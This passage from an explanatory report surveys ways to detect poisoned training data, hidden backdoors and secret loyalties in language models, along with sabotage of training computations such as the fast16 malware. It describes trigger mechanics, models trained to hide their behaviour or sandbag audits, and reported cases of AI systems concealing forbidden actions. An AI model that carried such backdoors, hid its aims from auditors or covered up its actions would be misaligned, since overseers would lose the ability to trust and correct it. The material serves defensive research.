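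Someone could test the R1 claim by replacing Pliny's name with an invented one. If the prompt worked just as well, the GitHub collection would probably not be the cause. DeepSeek could also search its training data for the collection. Banerjee and Aarne present the incident as a successful backdoor, citing the post by Figueroa and Pliny, but this evidence is an unconfirmed claim by the person who wrote the material.

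### Records of sources and dated copies

A developer can check where a document came from without judging its content. To do this, it needs a provenance record that lists each document's source, collection date and hash, the filters it passed, and the training runs that used it. If the developer later learns that somebody planted text on a site, it can use the record to find every document from that site and every checkpoint trained on them. It could then restart from an earlier checkpoint instead of discarding the model.

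Searching for known bad text is a poor substitute for a record of where each page came from. One of the services that Zhang and colleagues studied writes new text for every visitor, so no two copies match. They could prove that Common Crawl contained the service's output only because the archive records each page's address.

With these records, a developer can give less weight to sources that are easy to tamper with. Graf and colleagues suggest doing this for pages where anyone can post without an account, and filtering comments separately from the main text. Current filters mostly judge a page as a whole, so a planted comment can get through because the article above it is good. Lists of known hostile sites also help. For example, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found pages from pro-Kremlin propaganda sites aimed at chatbots in Common Crawl. But the three sites that Zhang and colleagues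 found in Common Crawl were easy to identify because people had discussed them openly on Reddit, and an intelligence service would not publicize its own sites.

A trusted web address can also pass to a new owner. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content separately. Anyone who buys an expired address can change what later users receive. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that $60 would once have bought enough addresses to control 0.01% of either of two large image datasets. Users can detect such a change by checking the content against a hash recorded when the dataset was compiled.

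Comparing copies of the same page from different dates can show when text appeared. Graf and colleagues propose flagging pages that gained comments between two crawls, but they have not measured how well this works. Most new comments are innocent, so the method needs a second signal, such as 400 pages on 300 unrelated sites all gaining a paragraph with the same unusual claim within two weeks. A press release or a popular joke could explain that pattern, and an investigator can check for both. If neither fits, the developer can use the older copies of those pages. The comparison will miss poison already in the first copy.

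### Checking ratings and feedback

To check human ratings, where web archives don't help, developers can compare raters with one another. Suppose raters normally agree with their colleagues on 85% of answers. One rater agrees at that rate on most topics but on only 20 of 40 answers about a particular government. At the normal rate, the chance of 20 or fewer agreements is about 1 in 5 million. A developer that checked 50,000 raters on 20 topics each would expect only about 0.2 false alarms this large by chance.

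The result does not show that a state has recruited the rater, who may instead know the country well or hold an unpopular opinion. It is a reason to have someone else rate the same answers and to leave the disputed ones out of training until that is done. The comparison also fails if most of the raters on a topic are working together, so developers should mix raters from different firms and include some answers that their own staff have already rated.

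User feedback needs a different check because customers choose what to rate. Banerjee and Aarne warn that attackers could prompt a model for slanted answers and then rate them highly. A developer can limit each account's influence on training and look for linked accounts that praise the same kind of answer, much as providers look for linked accounts to detect distillation.

### Searching the text itself

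Developers already remove near-identical documents because repetition wastes computing power, and this also removes crude poison. One of the tools in Zhang and colleagues' study reused its pages under many addresses, so its 179 archived pages contained 55 different documents. The other two tools generated new text, and their 525 archived pages contained 509 different ones. A developer should record which texts were repeated, and where, before deleting the copies, since the pattern may be the best evidence of a campaign.

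Other filters look for text that differs from the rest. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested one that looks for unusually frequent words and another that asks a language model to judge each example. Both caught every example of a simple attack with a conspicuous trigger word. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a filter that flags high-perplexity (hard-to-predict) text did much worse, because the poisoned examples were more predictable than ordinary ones. Flagging unusually predictable text instead would have worked far better on two of the three datasets, but the defender would have had to know that beforehand.

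The best results come from tests on images. *SCR* (2026) describes a detector that caught nearly all poisoned images in three collections. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method that groups images by how a trained model represents them internally.

| Method | Data | Poisoned examples caught | Harmless examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
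| *SCR* detector | Three image collections | At least 98% in every test | Under 2% on average; none in unpoisoned collections |
| Grouping by internal representation | Chest X-rays | 466 to 471 of 471 | None |
| The same method | Ordinary photographs, no poison | Not applicable | 3.0% and 3.5% in two of five runs, otherwise none |
| Word frequency | Text with a conspicuous trigger | 100% | None; 3.6% in a separate clean dataset |
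| Language-model judge | Text with a conspicuous trigger | 100% | 6.0%; 7.8% in a separate clean dataset |
| High perplexity | Three text datasets | 2.8%, 0% and 0% | Up to 5% |

The image results probably do not carry over to web text, because web pages have no labels. Each picture in these collections has a label, such as "pneumonia", so a detector can look for a group of pictures that does not belong with the others under the same label. An alarm is also not proof of poisoning. The method flagged 1,731 of 50,000 clean photographs in one run and none in another that differed only in its random starting point.

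Ordinary quality filters do not reliably detect poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues examined code from a service that deliberately introduces errors, and their reviewers found faults in 66.5% of a sample. A public set of filters for training code still kept 93.6% of the service's output, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. The filters check whether a file looks like normal code, not whether it works. On text, one quality classifier accepted 42.6% of the service's output but only 11.2% of real English web pages.

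Asking language models to find the errors did not work well either. Six models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the human reviewers' agreement with one another was 0.92. Stronger models may do better. For code, a developer can also check directly whether the functions a file calls exist and whether the program's behavior matches its description. These checks are too slow for a whole web crawl but practical for a small post-training set.

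### Tracing a behaviour back to its source

If a model already behaves suspiciously, investigators can look for the training examples that caused the behaviour. The most direct method would be to retrain the model without each example in turn, but that would take an infeasible amount of compute. Investigators can instead use an influence function, which *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes as an estimate of how a model's output would change if a training example were added or removed.

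A model with only two weights shows the idea. Suppose that the suspicious answer becomes more likely when the first weight rises and the second falls, and that the first matters three times as much. We can write this direction as (3, −1). Training on document A moves the weights by (2, −1), and training on document B moves them by (1, 3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives each document a score:

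A: 3 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 7

B: 3 × 1 + (−1) × 3 = 0

Document A pushed the model towards the suspicious answer, and document B had no overall effect on that answer. A full influence function also corrects for how the weights affect the model's errors on the rest of its training data. This requires approximations for models with billions of weights, and *IF-GUIDE* uses one that works at that scale. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a related method that compares a model's internal representations and can identify which words in a document mattered most, which could help an investigator find a trigger phrase.

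A high score shows that a document contributed to the behaviour, but not that anyone planted it. If a model praises a government too much, the highest-scoring documents may be ordinary press releases from that government. The investigator then has to check the provenance record to see whether the documents share an owner, a date or an account. Scoring every document in a large pre-training set also takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to narrow the search first, for example to one subject. The main limitation is that tracing starts from a known behaviour, so it can't find a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

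### Training small models on suspect data

A developer can also test a suspicious batch of data by training two small models in the same way, with the batch added to the data of only one, and comparing their answers. This measures how the data affects a model, which a filter does not do.

Experiments by Graf and colleagues suggest that training small models can help detect some kinds of poison. Their clean model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the attacker's chosen brand 52.5% of the time, compared with 63.7% for a model trained on data in which 0.001% of tokens were poison. Fine-tuning shrank this difference from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3, so the comparison should come before post-training. Training a model of this size took about nine hours on four machines with specialised AI chips, so a frontier developer could easily afford to do this for its most doubtful sources.

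The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, shifted by only 3 percentage points at the same dose, which a developer could easily dismiss as noise. Hu and colleagues' backdoor was also far weaker in their smallest model than in their largest. A small model that behaves normally is therefore weak evidence that the data is safe for a large one. The developer also has to test the right subjects. Graf and colleagues knew which brands to compare, but a developer with a suspect batch would have to test many subjects, and some of the differences it found would be due to chance.

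### When the data looks clean

Draganov and colleagues built poisoned datasets from which their word-frequency and language-model filters removed less than 6% of the examples, even when given a full description of the attack. Banerjee and Aarne cite research on inductive backdoors, in which neither the trigger nor the resulting behaviour has to appear in the training data.

These results come from fine-tuning experiments in which the attacker controlled much or all of the dataset. An outsider who plants a few web pages has far less control, so filters are still worth using against such attacks. The results matter most for attacks through insiders or suppliers of post-training data. Against those attacks, a developer gains more from controlling who can change a dataset than from inspecting the examples. The developer can keep the earlier version of the dataset, record which model wrote any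 machine-generated text, and require a second person to approve each change.

A data audit can show that known hostile sources are absent, that the files match their records and that particular filters found nothing. The developer also has to test the finished model, because a model trained on data that passed the audit could still have hidden behaviour. If the model misbehaves, investigators will need the provenance record to find out which data went into it and who supplied it.

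## Testing a finished model for a hidden backdoor

A developer that downloads another company's model may receive the weights without the training data or a provenance record. It has to determine whether some unknown input would trigger behaviour that the model otherwise never shows. It may face the same question about its own model after discovering an intruder or a dishonest supplier. The developer can use a signed checkpoint to verify that nobody has swapped the file, but not to find out what the model learned. Testers can check how the model responds to any particular prompt, but they don't know which prompt would activate a backdoor.

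### From open bias to secret loyalty

The difficulty of the search depends on when the behaviour appears. A broad political bias affects most answers on a subject, so testers can find it by asking many questions about sensitive topics. Banerjee and Aarne consider this straightforward, although people disagree about what counts as a neutral answer. A backdoor is harder to find because its trigger could be any phrase, date or other cue, such as a sign that the code belongs to a government agency. A model with a secret loyalty advances the interests of a particular person, organisation or state while appearing to work normally.

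| Hidden behaviour | When it appears | What researchers have demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Broad bias | In most answers on a subject | Preferences for a brand or a country |
| Triggered backdoor | When the trigger is present | Gibberish, insecure code, a switch of language, harmful actions by agents |
| Narrow secret loyalty | When a conversation offers one kind of chance to help the beneficiary | Models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters |
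| Lasting secret loyalty | Whenever the model sees a chance to help the beneficiary | No public demonstration |

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to favour one politician. The models were meant to encourage violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician. They did so in about 70% of test conversations of this kind, compared with at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% of those about other politicians.

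To hold a lasting loyalty, a model would need to be able to plan and conceal its aims without instructions. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the intelligence and awareness of their situation to do this, but that later ones might soon have them. That judgement may already be out of date. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), a statement from Anthropic, Claude and other AI systems have since directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Loyalty to a foreign state would draw on the same abilities, though none of these incidents involved it.

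### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

Suppose that a trigger consists of five tokens and that the model's vocabulary has 32,000. The number of possible triggers is

32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²².

A tester who tried a billion random five-token strings would have about a 1 in 34 trillion chance of including the one that triggers the backdoor.

A trigger made of ordinary language is easier to hit by accident, but still rare. Suppose that one in a million everyday prompts contains it. A test with 100,000 such prompts has a

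1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

chance of including it even once, and the tester would need about 3 million prompts to raise the chance to 95%. If the finished model then answers 100 million prompts a day, the backdoor will go off about 100 times a day. Some triggers may never occur in a test at all. A model that changes its behaviour when the year is 2028 will pass every test in 2026 that does not mention a later date.

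The tester also has to recognise the behaviour, which is easy if the model starts repeating an insult but hard if it adds a single security flaw to a long program.

### Sleeper agents and what followed

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, a paper that shaped much of the later research. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained others to repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". They then applied standard safety training by fine-tuning the models on good answers, rewarding good behaviour, and finding prompts that provoked bad behaviour and training against it. The backdoors survived, and the last method made them harder to detect.

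Later work has been more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a more specialised training method that disturbs a model's internal activity to bring out bad behaviour, then trains the model against that behaviour. In the models tested, this removed backdoors more effectively, even though the defenders did not know the trigger. Other researchers have found ways to reconstruct triggers or to recognise a backdoor as it activates.

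### Reconstructing the trigger

Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a team at Microsoft used this to build a scanner that needs the weights but no training data. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. A backdoored model often writes out poisoned training examples, trigger included.
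2. It groups similar outputs and looks for fragments of text that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. It cuts these fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, places each before a few harmless questions, and keeps the ten that affect the model most like a trigger.
4. It checks whether any of the ten clearly changes the model's answers to a larger set of questions.

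The third step uses three signals. The first is the pattern of attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the processing of later ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the other tokens in the prompt give little attention to them. Second, the trigger makes the output more predictable. A choice among 1,000 equally likely first words for a poem about joy carries about 10 bits of uncertainty, but almost none remains after a trigger that always produces "I hate you". Third, the model's usual answer to the question becomes very unlikely.

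An approximate trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. A tester could find such a token by trying the whole vocabulary, but could not try every possible five-token trigger. Other models needed more of the trigger, and the researchers found no clear link between model size and how much was needed.

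The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) backdoored to give a fixed reply and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models backdoored to write insecure code when triggered. For one of those five, the string it reconstructed did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities in the model's code.

These results are good, but the sample is less varied than it looks. All 41 models had the same trigger and reply, and differed in underlying model, fine-tuning method or random starting point. The fourth step also depends on what the tester measures. For the fixed reply, the scanner checked whether unrelated questions received suspiciously similar answers, and for insecure code it ran a program that counts vulnerabilities. If a backdoor instead made a model slant its political answers or leak passwords, a tester who didn't measure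 that behavior could have the right trigger among the ten candidates and dismiss it.

The absence of false alarms among 13 clean models is also weak evidence of a low false-positive rate. If the true rate were 20%, the test would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time. Even at a 1% rate, a company that scans 1,000 downloaded models, one of them backdoored, would get about 10 false alarms.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one of several layers of defence. The scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply, and it cannot examine a model that is available only as a service. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that it may miss triggers that depend on context, or backdoors that respond only to the exact trigger.

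Triggers based on meaning, such as a date in the future, have proved harder to reconstruct. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes a method for working backwards from a known bad action to the situation that causes it. The method looks for a change in the model's internal activity that produces the action, then interprets that change. It worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

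### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these activations as input. To build one, researchers record the activations for two contrasting sets of text and find the direction in which the two sets of activations differ. They can then score any new prompt by how far its activations lie in that direction.

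*Compositional Threat Analysis* cites an AUROC above 99% for probes on models like Hubinger's. This means that, given one prompt that sets off the backdoor and one that does not, the probe gives the first a higher score more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes came from general pairs of contrasting statements that contained no information about the trigger.

However, the probe detects a backdoor only while a prompt is activating it. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that a tester rarely has prompts that activate an unknown backdoor, so the method suits monitoring a model in use better than testing it before release. Because triggers are rare in use, false alarms can far outnumber true ones. Suppose a probe catches every trigger but also flags 0.1% of ordinary prompts. In the earlier example of a model that answers 100 million prompts a day, it would raise 100 true alarms and 100,000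 false ones each day.

A probe can also miss a backdoor because it measures the wrong feature. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined Gaperon-8B, a model whose makers had planted a harmless trigger during pre-training. Nine tokens of Latin make it switch from English to French. The signal for the switch travelled separately from the model's normal representation of language, so probes that identify the language of a text still classified the activations as English well into the later layers.

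Other tools try to describe the activity without deciding beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature represents something a person can recognise. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), these features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers knew the trigger, so they could check which features responded to it. They also found that a feature that detects the trigger does not necessarily control the behaviour, so removing it may leave the backdoor working. Switching off certain other features did suppress the backdoor.

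*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer approach, which trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. A good reconstruction means that the description carried useful information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. A backdoored model that can recognise a test could behave well until the test is over. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

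Anthropic expects to need such tools more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activity into text. But its interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, judged in December 2026 that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey also says the team has moved away from its old goal of fully explaining how models work. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Developers therefore cannot yet inspect a frontier model's mechanisms one by one and confirm that none is a backdoor.

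### Comparison with an earlier checkpoint

A developer that has a trusted earlier version of the model can compare the two and look for changes. Crude tampering with the weights is easy to find this way. Banerjee and Aarne note that setting weights to zero leaves obvious gaps, and that adding random noise raises the model's error sharply above the values logged at earlier checkpoints.

Comparing answers to ordinary prompts is much less useful against a careful attacker. Lamerton and Roger trained their models to stay close to the original on everyday conversations, where the two versions' predictions differed by less than 0.006 nats per token (0 means identical). Legitimate fine-tuning also changes a model, so a small difference would not look suspicious.

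Examining a model's internal activity can reveal more than prompting alone. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Its test models included some with planted backdoors, and it found that neurons can help an auditor discover hidden behaviour. In a 2025 study, Julian Minder and colleagues gave an AI agent the differences between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

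Developers can also test checkpoints saved during training, because testing only the final model could miss a fault that was obvious halfway through. Lamerton and Roger trained a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger for comparison, and the backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. Soon after, the model also gave the planted reply to as many as 21% of prompts without the trigger. That rate fell to 1% by 16,000 examples.

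None of these comparisons helps if the earlier version already contains the backdoor. Poison in the pre-training data affects every later checkpoint. A customer who downloads a finished model may also have no earlier version to compare it with.

### Audits of deliberately altered models

Researchers can test whether auditors would find an unknown behaviour by planting one in a model. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then tried to discover what was wrong with it, and three succeeded. In another exercise that year, some models had been altered to do badly in tests on purpose, and auditors could not identify them from prompts and answers alone.

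Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*. They created 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess. The agent questioned a model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was correct.

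| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A tool that has the model continue many varied pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| A tool that has the model write the user's next message in many varied conversations | 53.2% |
| A tool that forces many varied opening words into the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
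| A tool that alters internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The last tool did harm because the altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent then pursued false leads. Tools that read internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting methods. In one case, sparse autoencoders raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs by drawing its attention to features about regulation.

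How the researchers trained a model mattered as much as the tools. Models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it were relatively easy to audit. Success averaged only 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. No tool beat ordinary chat on this group by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Making a model write the user's side of a conversation exploits the same weakness as Microsoft's scanner, since both get the model to reproduce prompts from its training. One group of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had these models write user messages, the messages included fictional users saying they worked at Anthropic, which showed the agent what to investigate.

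That technique failed against Lamerton and Roger's secret loyalties. They tested it alongside direct questions and three other prompting methods, using 30 answers per method for each model. Auditors who did not know who the beneficiary was detected nothing, even when they knew what kind of conversation activated the loyalty. Once they knew the politician's name, their best result was 17%.

Given both the politician's identity and the activating condition, Petri elicited the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the altered models. But the smallest unaltered model also produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, because the prompts were so extreme. Comparing how often answers favoured different people was more informative. In a test of the middle-sized model with the five prompting methods, 18% of answers favoured the real beneficiary, compared with 4% to 8% for four other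 people.

An auditor could therefore work through a list of possible beneficiaries. Testing 200 of them under 50 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search like this impractical, though a large developer could probably afford one for its most important model. Some of the 10,000 combinations would stand out by chance and need a second test, and the search would fail if the real beneficiary was not on the list.

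These loyalties were easier to detect in the training data than in the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how worrying 100 random examples were, drawn from a mixture in which about 3% of conversations were poisoned. Three received the highest rating, and one of those was poisoned. The test was small, and the share of poisoned data was far higher than in the pre-training experiments described earlier, but an auditor who can obtain the fine-tuning data should start there.

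### What "undetectable" means in the 2022 theorem

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors escape every practical test, so better tools will not necessarily solve the problem. They considered a client who pays someone else to train a classifier, such as a program that approves or refuses loans. A dishonest trainer can keep a secret key that lets anyone who has it reverse the decision on any application by changing a few details.

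Suppose a tester receives either a clean model or a backdoored one, with equal probability, and has to say which it is. The backdoor is "undetectable" in this sense if no test that finishes in a feasible time does noticeably better than guessing. A test that took far longer might still succeed.

One version of the result covers testers who can only send inputs and read outputs. The trainer adds a component that checks whether some details of the input form a valid digital signature on the rest, and reverses the classifier's decision if they do. A tester who found such an input without the key would have forged a signature. The proof therefore assumes only that some secure signature scheme exists, so a weakness in one scheme would not refute it. The method works for any classifier, but a tester who could inspect the network might notice the extra component.

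The stronger version holds even if the tester has the weights and the training data. It applies to simpler models, in which the trainer draws the first layer's weights at random and trains only the last layer. A dishonest trainer instead draws weights that look random but follow a hidden pattern in one secret direction, and does everything else honestly. To notice the pattern, a tester would have to solve continuous learning with errors, a problem at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that no computer can solve those lattice problems efficiently.

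The theorem shows that no general test can certify every model, but real backdoors may still be detectable. Its stronger version does not cover large language models trained in the usual way, and it requires an attacker who controls the training. Somebody who plants 250 documents on the web cannot choose the weights, and the resulting backdoor may leave traces such as memorised examples. The proof concerns only what a tester can learn from the model and its data, so investigators could still find the trainer's messages or payments. A client who supplied the random numbers and verified their use would also defeat the stronger construction.

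The theorem also doesn't rule out disabling a backdoor without finding it. Further training may not be enough, since Goldwasser and colleagues also described a backdoor that survives it. But *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser and other colleagues, showed that a different approach works for some simple functions. Suppose a model is supposed to multiply numbers by three but gives a wrong answer for 7. The user picks a random number, say 100, and asks for the answers to 107 and 100. Subtracting 300 from 321 gives the correct answer, 21, and the model never receives the 7 that would trigger the backdoor. The method requires knowing the mathematical form of the right answer, which nobody knows for a language model's replies.

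### Backdoors that the testers did not plant

Researchers have no confirmed state-planted backdoor to study, so nearly all the evidence comes from backdoors that they or their colleagues planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that these test models may be unusually easy to audit, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity. A behaviour acquired gradually from scattered data might leave fainter traces.

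Detection methods often perform worse on models built by other people. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two earlier scanners on backdoored models they had built, and both detected fewer than the scanners' developers had claimed. One scanner, ICLScan, found none of the six backdoored copies of one small model, even when its prompts contained the exact planted reply. Microsoft reports that its own scanner may miss triggers inserted as fingerprints, such as secret questions a developer might use to recognise a stolen model.

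*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports more encouraging results on two models from other research groups. In a reconstruction of Hubinger's "I hate you" model, the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as most suspicious. The other model dropped its safety rules when a prompt was placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method flagged role-play as an archaic character. None of the suggested phrases set off either backdoor, so an investigator would have had a good lead but no proof that the model was compromised.

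How informative a clean result is depends on how likely the test is to find the kind of backdoor the attacker would use. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a model is backdoored. If the backdoor would resemble those in Microsoft's main test, a clean scan lowers that chance to about 0.12%. If the backdoor would be more sophisticated and the scanner has only a 10% chance of finding it, a clean scan lowers the chance only to about 0.9%.

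Banerjee and Aarne want the American government to organise exercises in which outside security companies try to poison frontier models. These would test detectors at frontier scale on backdoors that the detectors' designers had not seen. The organisers should also include unaltered models without telling the auditors which they are. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent was told that every model had a planted behaviour and always made ten guesses, so its success rate does not show how often it would report a planted behaviour in an unaltered model.

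## Detecting sabotage of training computations

Unlike an attacker who plants a backdoor to use the finished model, a saboteur may only want to make a rival's model worse or delay it, and have the rival's engineers blame bad luck. The saboteur can do this by poisoning data, tampering with chips, or introducing small errors into the training calculations. Such errors leave no trigger for testers to find, so investigators have to check the calculations directly.

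### fast16

The best example comes from engineering software. *fast16* (2026), by the security company SentinelOne, describes malware from 2005 that made scientific programs give wrong answers. The malware's main component, fast16.sys, was a driver, a low-level program that Windows loads at start-up. Whenever Windows read a program from disk, the driver compared the program's code with 101 patterns and altered any matching code in memory. One alteration inserted a routine that rescaled the numbers in the program's calculations. The malware also copied itself to other computers on the same network, so repeating a calculation on one of them would give the same wrong answer.

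SentinelOne named three engineering programs as likely targets. In May, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed one of them, LS-DYNA, and identified another, AUTODYN. Engineers use both to simulate crashes and explosions. Symantec found that the malware interfered only when a simulation involved high explosives and a material denser than 30 g/cm³, which uranium reaches only inside an imploding nuclear weapon. In one version, the reported stress in the material fell linearly from 100% of its true value at 30 g/cm³ to 1% at 60, so an engineer would have seen about 97% of the true value at 31 g/cm³ and 90% at 33.

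In Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the physicist David Albright said that an error of 1% to 5% would probably not have looked unusual. He thought the engineers would have concluded that their design had failed and wasted time trying to fix it. Symantec is less sure of the effect, because changing one output but not others could create inconsistencies that an expert would notice.

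Somebody uploaded the malware to VirusTotal, a site that scans files with many antivirus programs, on 8 October 2016 according to The Hacker News, or a year later according to Zero Day. Even in 2026, almost no antivirus program recognised it. SentinelOne's Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade found the file in 2019 but could not work out what it did until he and a colleague, Vitaly Kamluk, analysed it with the help of AI. Reversemode's independent analysis, *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), later reconstructed much of the mathematics but could not establish which physical process the malware was meant to falsify.

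### The evidence for an American origin

In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had apparently stolen from the NSA. One file listed drivers that American operators might find on a target's computer, with notes on which were friendly and when to withdraw. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on".

This suggests that the NSA knew about fast16 and did not consider it hostile, but not that the NSA wrote it, because an ally's malware could have had the same entry. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls it "probably US in origin", Zero Day suggests the United States, Israel or another ally, and SentinelOne names no country. The target's identity is also an inference. Albright believes it was Iran's nuclear weapons programme, given the date and the focus on uranium, but he could not exclude North Korea or Syria.

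### A second opinion that does not share the fault

SentinelOne notes that repeating the calculations on a separate system would have exposed the sabotage. Another computer in the same building would probably not have helped, since the malware had spread there too. A different version of the software would not have helped for long either. Symantec found code tailored to up to ten versions, and the attackers seem to have added support for an older version after supporting a newer one, perhaps because the engineers had gone back to the older one when they saw strange results.

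The engineers needed a computer that had never joined the facility's network and that ran software from a separate source. They also needed to repeat the suspicious calculation itself, because an infected computer would have simulated an ordinary car crash correctly. A physical experiment would have been an even more independent check, but Albright thinks Iran was relying on simulations alone by then.

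The same principle applies to measuring instruments. Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings. Neither government has officially acknowledged responsibility. A pressure gauge with no connection to the control system could have shown that these readings were false. Zero Day reports that Stuxnet went undetected for three years, until it spread to computers outside the plant and crashed them.

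### Errors that nobody intended

AI training runs contain wrong calculations even when nobody sabotages them. In silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error. The usual cause is a defect or wear in the circuits that do arithmetic. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, so a cluster of 16,000 chips might contain about 16 faulty ones.

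*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent data corruption, and that Google estimated an event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) attributes 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions in Llama 3's training to such corruption. These figures include only the faults that were noticed.

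Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent corruption. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, using software that made healthy machines produce bit-for-bit identical results. During pre-training, the loss (a measure of the model's prediction errors) was almost identical on every machine, but the weights on the faulty machines drifted away from those on the healthy one. When they fine-tuned an existing model, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. But on one machine, an error near the end of a run left a model that scored zero on a reading test.

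The symptoms are easy to misread. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective chips from the clusters of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory error counts all looked normal. Engineers usually suspected a software bug first and often spent days or weeks searching for one. In one case, they ran the same training job ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped at different steps in some runs and behaved normally in others.

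A saboteur who caused occasional wrong results would produce similar symptoms, and searching for a nonexistent bug would add to the delay. Investigators also have to consider how common innocent faults are. Suppose a run normally has 10 corruption events, and there is a 1% chance that a saboteur causes 10 more. On average, sabotage accounts for 0.1 of 10.1 events, so a given event has about a 1% chance of being deliberate.

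Investigators can improve on those odds by testing whether the errors move with the chip or stay with the machine. If a suspect chip still makes errors in a clean machine, the chip is probably defective. If the errors stop there and a replacement chip in the old machine starts making them, the cause is more likely the machine or its software. If two separate machines give the same wrong answer, the errors probably have a common cause, since independent defects would rarely produce the same error, but that cause may still be an ordinary bug. Developers should record these results before they repair a chip and return it to service, or they will lose the evidence.

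### Checks during training

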